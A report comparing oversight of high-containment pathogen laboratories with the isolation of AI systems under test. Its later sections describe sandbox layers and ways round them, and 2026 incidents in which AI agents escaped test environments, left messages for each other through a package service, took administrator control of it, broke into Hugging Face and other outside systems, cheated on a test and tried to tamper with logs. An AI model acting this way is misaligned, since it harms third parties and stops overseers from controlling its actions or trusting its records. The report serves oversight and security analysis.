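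Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations for the government, found that Defra had assigned less than half of one official's time to all the laboratories with the most dangerous animal pathogens. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*, from June 2008, quotes his view that an independent regulator would have acted on Merial's correspondence about the drains. Defra officials denied that regulation had caused the release. They told the committee that they knew of problems at Pirbright and were working on them, and that the site's managers were responsible for biosecurity there.

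Infection eventually reached eight farms, and farmers across Britain faced bans on moving and exporting animals. Defra's Secretary of State made repairs to the drains a condition of Merial's new licence. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the Prime Minister, reported that a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again on 19 November, but the repaired drains contained it. Merial and the institute were still not communicating properly. In April 2008 the Health and Safety Executive took over inspection from Defra. It later prosecuted the institute, by then called The Pirbright Institute, for licence breaches that the institute had reported itself. No virus had escaped, and the institute was fined £22,000.

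### Fort Detrick, 2018–2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick has BSL-4 laboratories for human pathogens. It relied on the base's steam plant to sterilise its wastewater until the plant failed in May 2018, then changed to a chemical system. Tests of the steam plant could not show whether the chemical system killed pathogens, so the institute had to validate its treatment again.

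CDC's select agent staff reacted quickly, telling USAMRIID on Friday 18 May that inspectors would arrive the following Monday, according to emails later released under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides arranged further visits for September and October 2018 and March 2019. The September agenda covered training in modified BSL-3 procedures, a tour of the laboratories and a review of validation studies, but what the studies tested is redacted. In March, the inspectors planned to enter the BSL-4 area and check whether the institute had made the corrections they had asked for in October.

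After an inspection in June 2019 found violations, CDC suspended USAMRIID's registration, which stopped its work with select agents from 18 July. Caree Vander Linden, a USAMRIID spokeswoman, told Meghann Myers of *Army Times* that the chemical system had "substantially increased the complexity of operating in containment laboratories". She said CDC had cited mechanical problems and human error among its reasons. CDC declined to give details.

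In November 2019 CDC partly lifted the suspension, allowing USAMRIID to work with select agents again if Army leaders and CDC approved each set of studies. After another site visit, CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, according to the U.S. Army (2020). Research on the new coronavirus had continued throughout because the virus was not a select agent.

USAMRIID and the Army said that nobody had found an infectious agent outside containment and that neither staff nor the public had been at risk. So CDC stopped the work before any known escape, whereas Defra let work at Pirbright continue for years after it knew that the drains were old and might carry live virus. Fort Detrick's problem was easier to notice because a whole plant failed on a particular date and the institute had to change its procedures. At Pirbright the pipes wore out gradually, and no single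 event forced a decision about stopping work. CDC also had less reason than Defra to keep a laboratory open, since Defra was the main customer for the research it was inspecting.

Fort Detrick still isn't a clear success for inspection. CDC had arranged at least four visits between the failure of the steam plant and the June inspection, and the problems it found in June were serious enough to close the programme. The suspension also had drawbacks, including a delay to tests of an Ebola vaccine in monkeys. The assurance that nothing escaped comes from the organisation that CDC suspended, and without the June findings outsiders can't judge how close the waste system came to releasing anything.

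## What inspectors of high-containment laboratories check, and what they miss

CDC could stop select agent work at Fort Detrick because an American laboratory needs a federal certificate to hold a listed pathogen, and the officials who issue the certificate can suspend it. The Federal Select Agent Program calls each certified organisation an "entity", which may be a university with many laboratories or a company with one. At the end of 2024 there were 230 entities, down from 291 in 2015, according to the program's 2024 annual report. Eight were approved for BSL-4 work: five federal bodies, two universities and one private non-profit organisation.

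### Getting and keeping a certificate

An applicant fills in a form listing the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access to them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. The FBI checks each person's records for legal bars to access, such as a conviction for a serious crime. In 2024 it found 18 people with such a bar. Inspectors then visit to compare the building with the form. The programme issues the certificate once the applicant meets every requirement, which can take years. One of the seven applications it approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

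The certificate covers only the rooms, agents and work on the form, so a laboratory has to apply again to change any of them. In 2024 the programme approved 960 changes, more than half of them to the description of a research project and 47 to a room or suite. Inspectors made only 15 visits mainly to assess a change, so officials must have approved most changes from documents alone. A laboratory must also renew the whole certificate, usually every three years.

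### The right to enter without notice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2005) requires laboratories to let officials inspect any site where regulated work takes place, and copy any records about that work, "without prior notification". It also allows an inspection before the programme issues a certificate. The Department of Agriculture has a matching rule for animal diseases. A CDC document on the inspectors' powers says they may enter any registered entity "at any time without any preconditions".

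Laboratories often know about inspections in advance. The programme uses its online system to schedule inspections and to give laboratories a preview of the items that inspectors will assess. According to the annual report, inspectors make both announced and unannounced visits, but it gives no count of either. The registration form also has a section on entry requirements for inspectors, and officials approved 34 changes to those sections in 2024. Some requirements are probably unavoidable, since nobody can safely enter a working suit laboratory without knowing how to use the suit.

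When a visit is announced, the engineers who run the fans will be there, and staff can decontaminate a room beforehand so that inspectors can look behind the equipment. But the laboratory also has time to tidy up. A surprise visit is more likely to catch bad habits, such as ignoring an alarm. Surprise matters less for finding a missed yearly test, because the gap in the records will be there on any day.

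### Observation and paperwork

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. An inspection can have several purposes, so the annual report counts each one under its main purpose:

| Type of inspection | What inspectors review | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of a registration where breaches are most likely, and often the response to earlier findings | 141 |
| Renewal | All registered rooms and documents | 24 |
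| Amendment | A proposed change that needs a visit, such as an extra laboratory | 15 |
| Maximum containment | BSL-4 rooms and the documents that go with them | 9 |
| New entity | Everything in a first application | 5 |
| Compliance | A registration, with a focus on compliance problems | 2 |

The eight BSL-4 entities had nine maximum containment inspections, a little more than one each on average. Most of the year's inspections were partial reviews, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong on a typical visit has not examined the whole laboratory.

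Inspectors' checklists cover more than the building. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*, for example, includes the laboratory's duty to let inspectors in and let them copy records.

An inspector can check some things directly, such as the pressure on the gauge beside an airlock, whether an interlocked door stays shut, and whether a worker leaving the laboratory completes the full sequence of showers. The inspector can also pick a vial from the inventory and ask to see it. But nobody can judge a HEPA filter by looking at its housing. The laboratory or its contractor runs the filter scans, staged fan failures and spore tests, perhaps months earlier, and the inspector reads the results. Most of the evidence about the main engineering controls therefore comes from the laboratory itself.

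Those records are still better evidence than a verbal assurance. Inspectors can copy any of them and compare a report of a fan test with the pressure log for the same afternoon, and the two would probably not match if the test was invented. They can also ask a technician to hold a smoke pencil to a door while they watch.

Records are also the only evidence for most of the year, since even a visit of five full days would cover less than 2% of it. To help fill the gap, the rules require the laboratory to inspect itself. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, each entity's "responsible official" must be physically present on site and ensure that somebody inspects every registered room at least once a year. That official works for the laboratory, so the self-inspection isn't independent.

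### Findings and penalties

After a visit, the programme aims to send the laboratory a written report within 30 business days. Its figures for 2025 list 164 final reports, which took 19 days on average, and 88% met the goal (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Two inspections produced findings serious enough to count as "immediate action observations", which have a deadline of ten business days, and both met it.

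Twenty reports were late, 19 of them because of a 43-day lapse in government funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when the programme kept only limited functions running. The summary does not say how many visits inspectors cancelled or postponed, so the wider effect on oversight is unclear. University and company laboratories can keep working when funding for inspectors lapses.

A laboratory answers a finding by uploading proof that it has fixed the problem, and inspectors may check the fix on a later visit. For serious and recurrent problems that pose no imminent danger, the laboratory can volunteer for a corrective action plan with target dates. If it declines, it must fix the problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration. Two entities were on such plans in 2024, one of them since 2020, so a laboratory can stay registered for more than three years while it corrects serious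 faults.

If a breach endangers people, animals or plants, officials can suspend all or part of a laboratory's registration until the laboratory corrects it. They can revoke the registration in the worst cases or after repeated failures. They can also refer a laboratory to federal investigators, who may seek fines, and they tell the FBI about possible crimes. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one entity to the investigators over its inventory and records, and sent the FBI 14 notifications, nine of which concerned lost material. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the programme attributed the other eight cases to record-keeping.

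A year without suspensions could mean that laboratories were complying or that inspectors were missing things. The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick is better evidence that the programme will use its powers, since it stopped select agent work at the Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. But the detailed findings stay confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether inspectors treat similar faults the same way.

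### What counts as a release

The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024. A "release" includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a cabinet. None of the 273 made anyone ill or spread infection outside a laboratory.

Unregistered entities, which the programme does not routinely inspect, sent 190 of the reports, while registered entities sent 83. Many unregistered laboratories are in hospitals, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it held a select agent. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 were at unregistered entities. The yearly total therefore depends more on how hospital laboratories handle unknown samples than on how well BSL-4 barriers work.

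All of these figures also depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Two federal watchdog offices let anyone report a problem confidentially, but since 2015 they have received no more than five reports a year.

### The criticisms of 2017

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the programme against GAO's criteria for effective oversight. Its 2017 report, *High-Containment Laboratories*, found weaknesses in the programme's independence, choice of targets and expertise.

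Independence was a problem because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run the programme and own laboratories that it regulates. An inspector from either agency could be judging the work of colleagues, and a harsh finding could embarrass the inspector's own employer. GAO found that the agencies had never assessed the risks of this arrangement. They had agreed who should inspect what, but GAO wanted controls to make sure they followed the agreement.

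GAO also reported that experts and laboratory staff were concerned that inspections might not focus on the most dangerous activities, partly because the programme had never formally identified them. It found that the programme had hired specialists and improved its training, but that gaps remained in both staffing and training. These gaps matter particularly at BSL-4, where an inspector may need to understand ventilation controls as well as viruses.

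GAO made 11 recommendations and has since marked them all as implemented. Since December 2017, the Department of Agriculture has led inspections of CDC's laboratories, and CDC has led inspections of the department's. Managers check this before and after each visit. An outside review finished in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and a senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks from then on. By September 2020, the programme had created 12 training courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones.

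Swapping inspectors removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the two agencies still run the programme together, and each knows that the other will inspect its laboratories. A separate regulator would avoid this. Laboratories owned by other parts of government, such as the Army's at Fort Detrick, are less of a problem for the programme's independence.

The programme now chooses its targets by giving each entity two scores. One is based on the registration form, including the entity's size and the agents it holds, and the other on past problems such as suspensions and severe findings. GAO had asked officials to identify high-risk activities, but these scores rank whole organisations. Past compliance helps predict future compliance, but it can't reveal a problem that earlier inspections missed. Defra, for example, relaxed its reporting requirements at Pirbright after a satisfactory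 inspection eight months before the outbreak.

### Live anthrax in the post

Inspectors look for ways a pathogen could accidentally escape from a room. In the largest known American failure of this kind, staff deliberately sent the pathogen out because they thought it was dead.

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced anthrax spores and killed them with gamma radiation so that other laboratories could use them safely, for example to test detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that bacteria grew from one of these samples. The Defense Department investigated and found that live spores from Dugway had reached nearly 200 laboratories over about 12 years, some directly and some through other recipients, though nobody became ill.

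An inspection of Dugway's air pressure, filters and showers would not have found this failure, because the spores did not leak through any of them. Killed spores do not count as a select agent, so the recipients needed no registration to hold them and had no reason to use high containment. The only safeguards against sending out live spores were the killing process and the test that followed it.

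That test usually involves putting part of the treated material in nutrient broth to see whether anything grows. Nobody can test all of it, since that would leave nothing to send. If a laboratory tests a fraction f of the material, n live spores remain, and they are spread evenly through it, then:

chance of missing all of them = (1 − f)^n

Suppose the laboratory tests 10% of a batch in which ten live spores remain. The chance of missing them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That chance falls below 1% only if the batch contains at least 44 live spores. So the test is good at catching a treatment that failed badly but poor at catching one that nearly worked. The test is even less reliable if radiation has damaged the surviving spores so that they grow too slowly for the tester to notice.

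The rules now cover inactivation. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a set of proposed rule changes, describes a "validated inactivation procedure" as one that the laboratory has confirmed with its own data. Some commenters wanted CDC to relax the testing requirements for the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, including the rule that laboratories test 10% of each treated sample, but CDC refused. Inspectors can now ask for the validation data, but here too they mostly read the laboratory's own test results.

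### Pathogens that nobody knew were there

In July 2014 government scientists clearing a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox virus. CDC found live virus in two of them. An international agreement allows only two laboratories in the world to hold smallpox virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia. The storeroom wasn't registered for smallpox because nobody knew the virus was there.

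This was an extreme example of a common problem. Since the select agent rules began in 2003, CDC has received at least 100 reports from entities that discovered a select agent or toxin they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had since left, and nobody had taken responsibility for their freezers. Some were labeled with names scientists no longer use, and others had sat untouched since decades before the rules existed.

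Inspectors have the right to enter any site where regulated work takes place, but they can use it only at sites they know about. At a registered laboratory they can compare the vials with the inventory, so what they look for depends on the inventory. A forgotten box in an unregistered department is not on any list. The total of 100 includes only the agents that people found and reported, and nobody knows how many others remain in storage.

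The law may also discourage reporting. Holding a select agent without registration can bring civil or criminal penalties, even if a previous employee left it there. In January 2024 CDC proposed to state explicitly that anyone who discovers such an agent must report it immediately. Until now, laboratories have reported these discoveries on a form meant for thefts, losses and releases. On 8 September 2026 CDC asked for comments by 9 November on a separate form for discoveries, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company. A separate form should help officials understand how these discoveries happen, but it will still depend on people recognising what they have found and being willing to admit it.

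### Inspection in other countries

The American programme regulates a list of dangerous agents because Congress created it after the attacks of 2001 to guard against deliberate misuse. British and Canadian regulation began with concern about accidents, and GAO found that regulators in both countries concentrate on biological safety and cover all potentially hazardous pathogens. In the United States, the select agent rules don't cover an unlisted pathogen, however much care it requires, as happened with the new coronavirus at USAMRIID.

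Britain also has a more independent regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. It inspects laboratories that work with pathogens but, unlike Defra at Pirbright, does not depend on them for research. It therefore has less reason to overlook a fault, though it still needs enough inspectors with the right training.

Oversight elsewhere varies widely. Global BioLabs, a project by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries in its 2023 report, of which 51 were operating and the rest were planned or under construction. The project also scored each country's rules, and scores were generally highest for biosafety, lower for biosecurity, and lowest for oversight of research that could be misused. The scores measure laws and institutions, so a country with good rules but few inspectors could still score well.

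No international body routinely inspects BSL-4 laboratories. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, has existed since 2019, but it is voluntary. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its member states agreed to exchange yearly declarations that include details of their maximum-containment laboratories, but only about half have submitted any in recent years. Nobody visits the laboratories to check whether the declarations are accurate.

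Governments spent several years negotiating an agreement that would have added visits to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose defence and commercial secrets. Even if the agreement had passed, inspectors would have been looking for weapons work and would not necessarily have tested the drains.

Smallpox is the exception. The World Health Organization normally inspects the two laboratories that hold the virus, in the United States and Russia, every two years and publishes its reports. Both governments admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive laboratories, so international inspection of BSL-4 laboratories is possible despite secrecy. But the arrangement covers only one virus at two sites, and it depends on an agreement that nobody else may hold that virus.

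## What an AI system's isolation consists of, and what an outsider can see of it

Federal inspectors know the boundaries of a BSL-4 laboratory because the operator has to list its rooms to get a certificate. AI developers don't submit a comparable list. Most of the boundary around an AI system under test consists of settings spread across several programs, some of which belong to other companies.

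### From the harness to the building

The innermost layer is the harness, because the model can act only through the tools the harness gives it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs its tests with a program called Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI is also preparing in case an AI system inside the sandbox tries to attack Inspect.

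The AI system's commands run in a container or a virtual machine. The main difference is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or send data. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and to get out, an AI system would also have to break the virtual machine monitor, a separate program that runs it. *SideKernel* (2026) ranks small virtual machines above containers but leaves other comparisons open because they depend on the attacker. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines, one setting can determine whether a job shares the kernel of its host machine.

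The operating system limits what each command can read, write and use. Engineers often leave gaps in these limits so that ordinary software will work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the defaults for Codex, its coding agent. Commands can write inside the project folder and read most of the computer, but cannot make network connections. OpenAI allows broad reading because compilers need files from all over the machine, even though some readable files may contain passwords or keys. The company also describes a way around the limits. The agent could alter a code-formatting tool stored in the project folder without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. If the user's editor runs that tool whenever the user saves a file, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

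Engineers can restrict an AI system's network access in several ways that might look the same on a diagram. They can set programs to send their traffic through a proxy, a server that checks each destination, but a program can ignore that setting and connect directly. They can instead have the kernel block all traffic that doesn't go to the proxy, or give the virtual machine no network device at all. The appendix to *Steerability via constraints* (2026) gives one team's full configuration for running agents on a laptop. A kernel rule sends all the agent's traffic to one address, where a proxy compares each destination with a text file of permitted sites. A carelessly written pattern in such a file could admit any site whose name contains a permitted one.

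Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program use an account. If engineers put a key inside the sandbox, the AI system can read it and use it wherever the network rules allow. A safer design keeps the key outside and has a separate program add it to approved requests. An outsider who finds a key in the sandbox doesn't know what it gives access to, because that information is in the issuing service's records.

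The next layer is the services the system is allowed to contact. The laptop team permitted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and several software libraries. A list of permitted sites controls where requests go but not what they do, and GitHub accepts uploads as well as downloads. Each service also has its own flaws, like the one in the software that OpenAI hosted for its models in July 2026.

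The outermost layer consists of the building, its cables and routers, and the people who can enter the server room. An unplugged cable is the part of the boundary most like a laboratory wall. But developers run many tests in cloud data centres, where the machines must be connected and the provider's software separates customers.

| Layer | What makes it a barrier | Where to look for it | Who can change it |
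|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tools it offers the model | Its code and settings | The developer or testing contractor |
| Container or virtual machine | Whether it shares a kernel with other programs | The file that starts it, and the cloud provider's systems | The developer or contractor, and the provider |
| Operating system | The files and resources that commands can use | Permission settings on the machine | Anyone with administrator rights |
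| Network | The destinations that traffic can reach | Firewall rules, proxy lists and cloud account settings | Network and cloud administrators |
| Credentials | The keys inside the sandbox and what they open | The sandbox and the services that issued the keys | The developer and those services |
| Permitted services | What each service will do when asked | The service's code and settings | The service's operator |
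| Building | The machines that the cables connect | The data centre and its cabling records | The data centre's owner |

### Why no single place shows the whole boundary

A developer may hire a contractor to test a model, and the contractor may rent machines from a cloud provider. The developer knows how it configured the model, the contractor knows the test environment, and the provider knows the building and the software that separates its customers. Each has to rely on the others for the rest. In 2026 OpenAI and Irregular, a testing contractor, ran an evaluation in which the model's instructions ruled out internet access but the environment allowed it.

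Traffic gets out if every rule on any one route allows it, even if all the other routes are closed. One well-written firewall file is therefore weak evidence of isolation, because traffic may have a route that bypasses that firewall. To work out what the system can reach, an outsider needs all the rules and a map of the routes.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), researchers at Fujitsu, argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim resting on several kinds of evidence needs a description of the test environment and a preserved record of what happened in it, and that the claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. If a developer documents its virtual machines and firewall thoroughly but not its credentials, the claim that the AI system could affect nothing outside is no stronger than the evidence about credentials.

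### What outsiders receive

The main public document about a new model is its system card, in which the developer describes its tests and safeguards. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, lists "agent sandboxing and configurable network access" among the product's protections. A reader learns from this that a sandbox exists and that somebody can change its network settings.

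Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to its longer *Risk Report* (2026). That report's appendix on monitoring has a section on sandboxing in training and evaluations, which starts on page 82 and is less than two pages long.

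Anthropic gave more detail on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company reported that no model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It had found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", but said none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This was candid, but an outsider cannot check it without knowing what the boundary was supposed to be. A cracked pipe at Pirbright was a breach whatever the managers had intended, but an open connection in a sandbox can be a breach, a misconfiguration or a permitted route, depending on what the developer intended.

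OpenAI reported in October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that AI agents it had assigned to attack its own defences had escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that the company had isolated from each other.

Developers have reasons to hold back the details. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. It gave the full version to an internal team and planned to show it to some external reviewers. A published plan of a sandbox could help an attacker, and it might end up in the training data of the next model tested there. American biosafety officials also keep completed inspection checklists confidential, but in their case government inspectors have seen the laboratory.

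Redaction also lets the developer decide which failures the public can learn from. Anthropic had one of its models review a draft of its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model's review included the criticism that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published this criticism but kept the incident redacted.

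Business customers may also receive a security certificate. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists several that OpenAI cites, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These outside checks can cover who may enter a server room or approve a change, but they don't normally involve an auditor trying to get out of a particular sandbox.

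Customers who commission tests may get only a contract clause promising isolation. An opinion column in SC Media (2026) contrasts a promise that "the environment is isolated" with a dated record of each test run, which would list the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the intended targets and the model's safeguards. If the contractor discovered a faulty setting three months later, it could use these records to tell each customer whether their tests had used that setting. With only the clause, the customer would know that the contractor had broken its promise but not which results to distrust.

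An outsider who runs an automated check on an AI system's isolation may learn little. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, has a check on whether Anthropic's agent environments confine an agent that has full control inside its sandbox. The check downloads the environment's configuration and passes the environment if it runs on Anthropic's cloud platform, on the grounds that the platform enforces the boundary. If the customer hosts the environment, the check returns an error, because LatticeFlow considers that only a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in or out, could verify the isolation. A pass therefore shows only that the agent runs on Anthropic's platform, and the customer still has to trust that platform to enforce the boundary.

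### Scales for grading a boundary

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing a model's weights. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

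These levels rate protection against a thief who starts outside and wants one file. They don't measure whether a sandbox can contain an AI system under test, which starts inside with permission to run commands.

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the blogger georgebuilds, presents a 2026 scale for rating sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation between the agent and its host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the scores and gives examples for each layer. The table shows those for the network layer.

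| Score | What the score means | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing limits the agent | Open internet access |
| 1 | The agent can ignore or get round the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the limit, but the operator can change it at any time | Software that intercepts all traffic and checks it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator can't loosen it during the session | A kernel rule that blocks all other destinations |
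| 4 | The thing to protect is not there to reach | No network device |

The scale takes account of who can change a barrier, which matters to an inspector because a score of 2 can go out of date while the inspector is still reading the settings. A score of 3 should hold until the session ends, though the operator can start the next session with different rules.

The separate scores also show when a sandbox is stronger at some layers than at others. To count as protected against data theft, a sandbox must score at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, scores 4, 2 and 1, so it fails despite its strong virtual machines. The tool nono scores 3 on all three and passes. Georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer, which would raise E2B's credentials score to 2 if a customer added a product called Warden.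 But this assumes the customer has connected the two correctly, and it makes the boundary depend on another company's settings too.

A more serious problem is that the scores describe the type of barrier, while RAND's levels describe the attacker that the security can withstand. A virtual machine with its own kernel scores 4 for separating the agent from the host, however good the AI system inside is at finding flaws. OpenAI's agents got out of hardened virtual machines, so a 4 doesn't mean escape is impossible. An inspector would want a description of the barrier and the results of attacks on it by a system at least as capable as the one under test.

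The taxonomy is also new. Georgebuilds has marked version 1.0 as "pending community review", and the guide treats scores based only on documents as preliminary, especially those of 3 or 4. In *The AI escape is a red herring* (TechRadar, 2026), the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, tried to score OpenAI's July test environment on the scale but found too little public information to score most of it. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and its public account didn't cover resource limits or access to files. He has a commercial interest in better sandboxes, but anyone can compare his scores with OpenAI's published account.

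### The case that software is easier to inspect

A sandbox's boundary is in some ways easier to inspect than a wall because most of it already exists as text. An engineer can export the settings and compare them with last month's in seconds. If the developer keeps the settings files in a version control system, an inspector can also see who changed a rule and when. BSL-4 inspectors may lack such a history for the program that controls the laboratory's fans.

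Tests of an AI system's isolation are also easier to repeat than tests of a laboratory's. A pressure decay test takes a room out of use for at least 40 minutes, and staff might not repeat it for a year. *Verification checks*, from the small open-source project claude-sandbox, describes 18 pass-or-fail checks on a working sandbox, followed by ten attempts to break out if all 18 pass. A single command starts the whole set and returns an error if anything fails, so engineers can run it automatically after every change. A developer could run something similar before every test of a model.

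Engineers can also build an identical copy of a sandbox from the same files and attack it as hard as they like, whereas nobody can build a second BSL-4 laboratory just to find out what breaks it. An inspector could test the copy from another country, without a protective suit or a tour of the plant room, and could use an AI system to attack it. AISI has published its sandboxing tools as open source and has helped outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research adopt them, so anyone can read the code those testers use, though not necessarily the settings for a particular test.

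All this depends on the developer handing over the real settings. An export shows the rules on the system that produced it, so an outsider needs some reason to believe that the AI ran on that same system. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reviews several products that control what an agent can reach, including Anthropic's, and identifies none that, as shipped, gives a third party a verifiable record of its access decisions. A laboratory inspector can check the operator's records by watching a smoke test. The nearest equivalent for a sandbox is for the outsider to run the probes on the live system, which requires access.

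## Cases in 2026 in which AI systems believed to be isolated were not

During 2026 several AI developers discovered that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report from July, mentions two early cases. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April, Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, received an email from the company's Mythos model, which was then being tested, about the model's activity on the internet. Developers published much more about the cases found that summer.

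### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the environment for its cybersecurity tests as isolated, and separate from its internal systems and the public internet, but OpenAI never cut the environment off completely. Each agent worked in its own container. Some tests were meant to have no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing. Many agents could also use OpenAI's internally hosted service for installing software packages. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but the package service did.

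The agents were not isolated from one another either. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the package service, and from mid-May agents in separate containers used the service to leave one another messages and requests for files, without needing a software flaw. An engineer who checked only whether a container could reach the internet would have missed this.

The agents needed a flaw to get online, and by 26 May they had found and used one in the package service. Around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline,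 blocked the routes it knew about, told the supplier about the flaw and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day, and on 9 July one got past the network controls through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the messages between agents were. At Pirbright, too, what some staff knew about the drains had not reached everyone who needed to know.

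Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

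On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Because the two companies kept their records separately, the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

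OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after they got back online and nearly eight weeks after agents first used a flaw to reach the internet. It stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems, removed the package service from the research environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections. On 25 July it stopped training and running the internal research model responsible for most of the attack.

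### The outside reviews

OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike, a security company, and OpenAI used it to check key findings. OpenAI also let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

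The reviewers confirmed that the separation between agents had failed on a large scale. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally saw. If they had, the reviewers would have lost much of their evidence about what crossed the boundary, so an operator needs to store logs where the system under test cannot write to them.

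OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin after the agents first accessed the internet in May, when an internal team had seen some of what was happening. The reviewers studied the agents' behaviour and did not test whether OpenAI's rebuilt environment works. The Decoder reported that METR has since set out the access a thorough investigation would need, including complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

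### Anthropic's old test records

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

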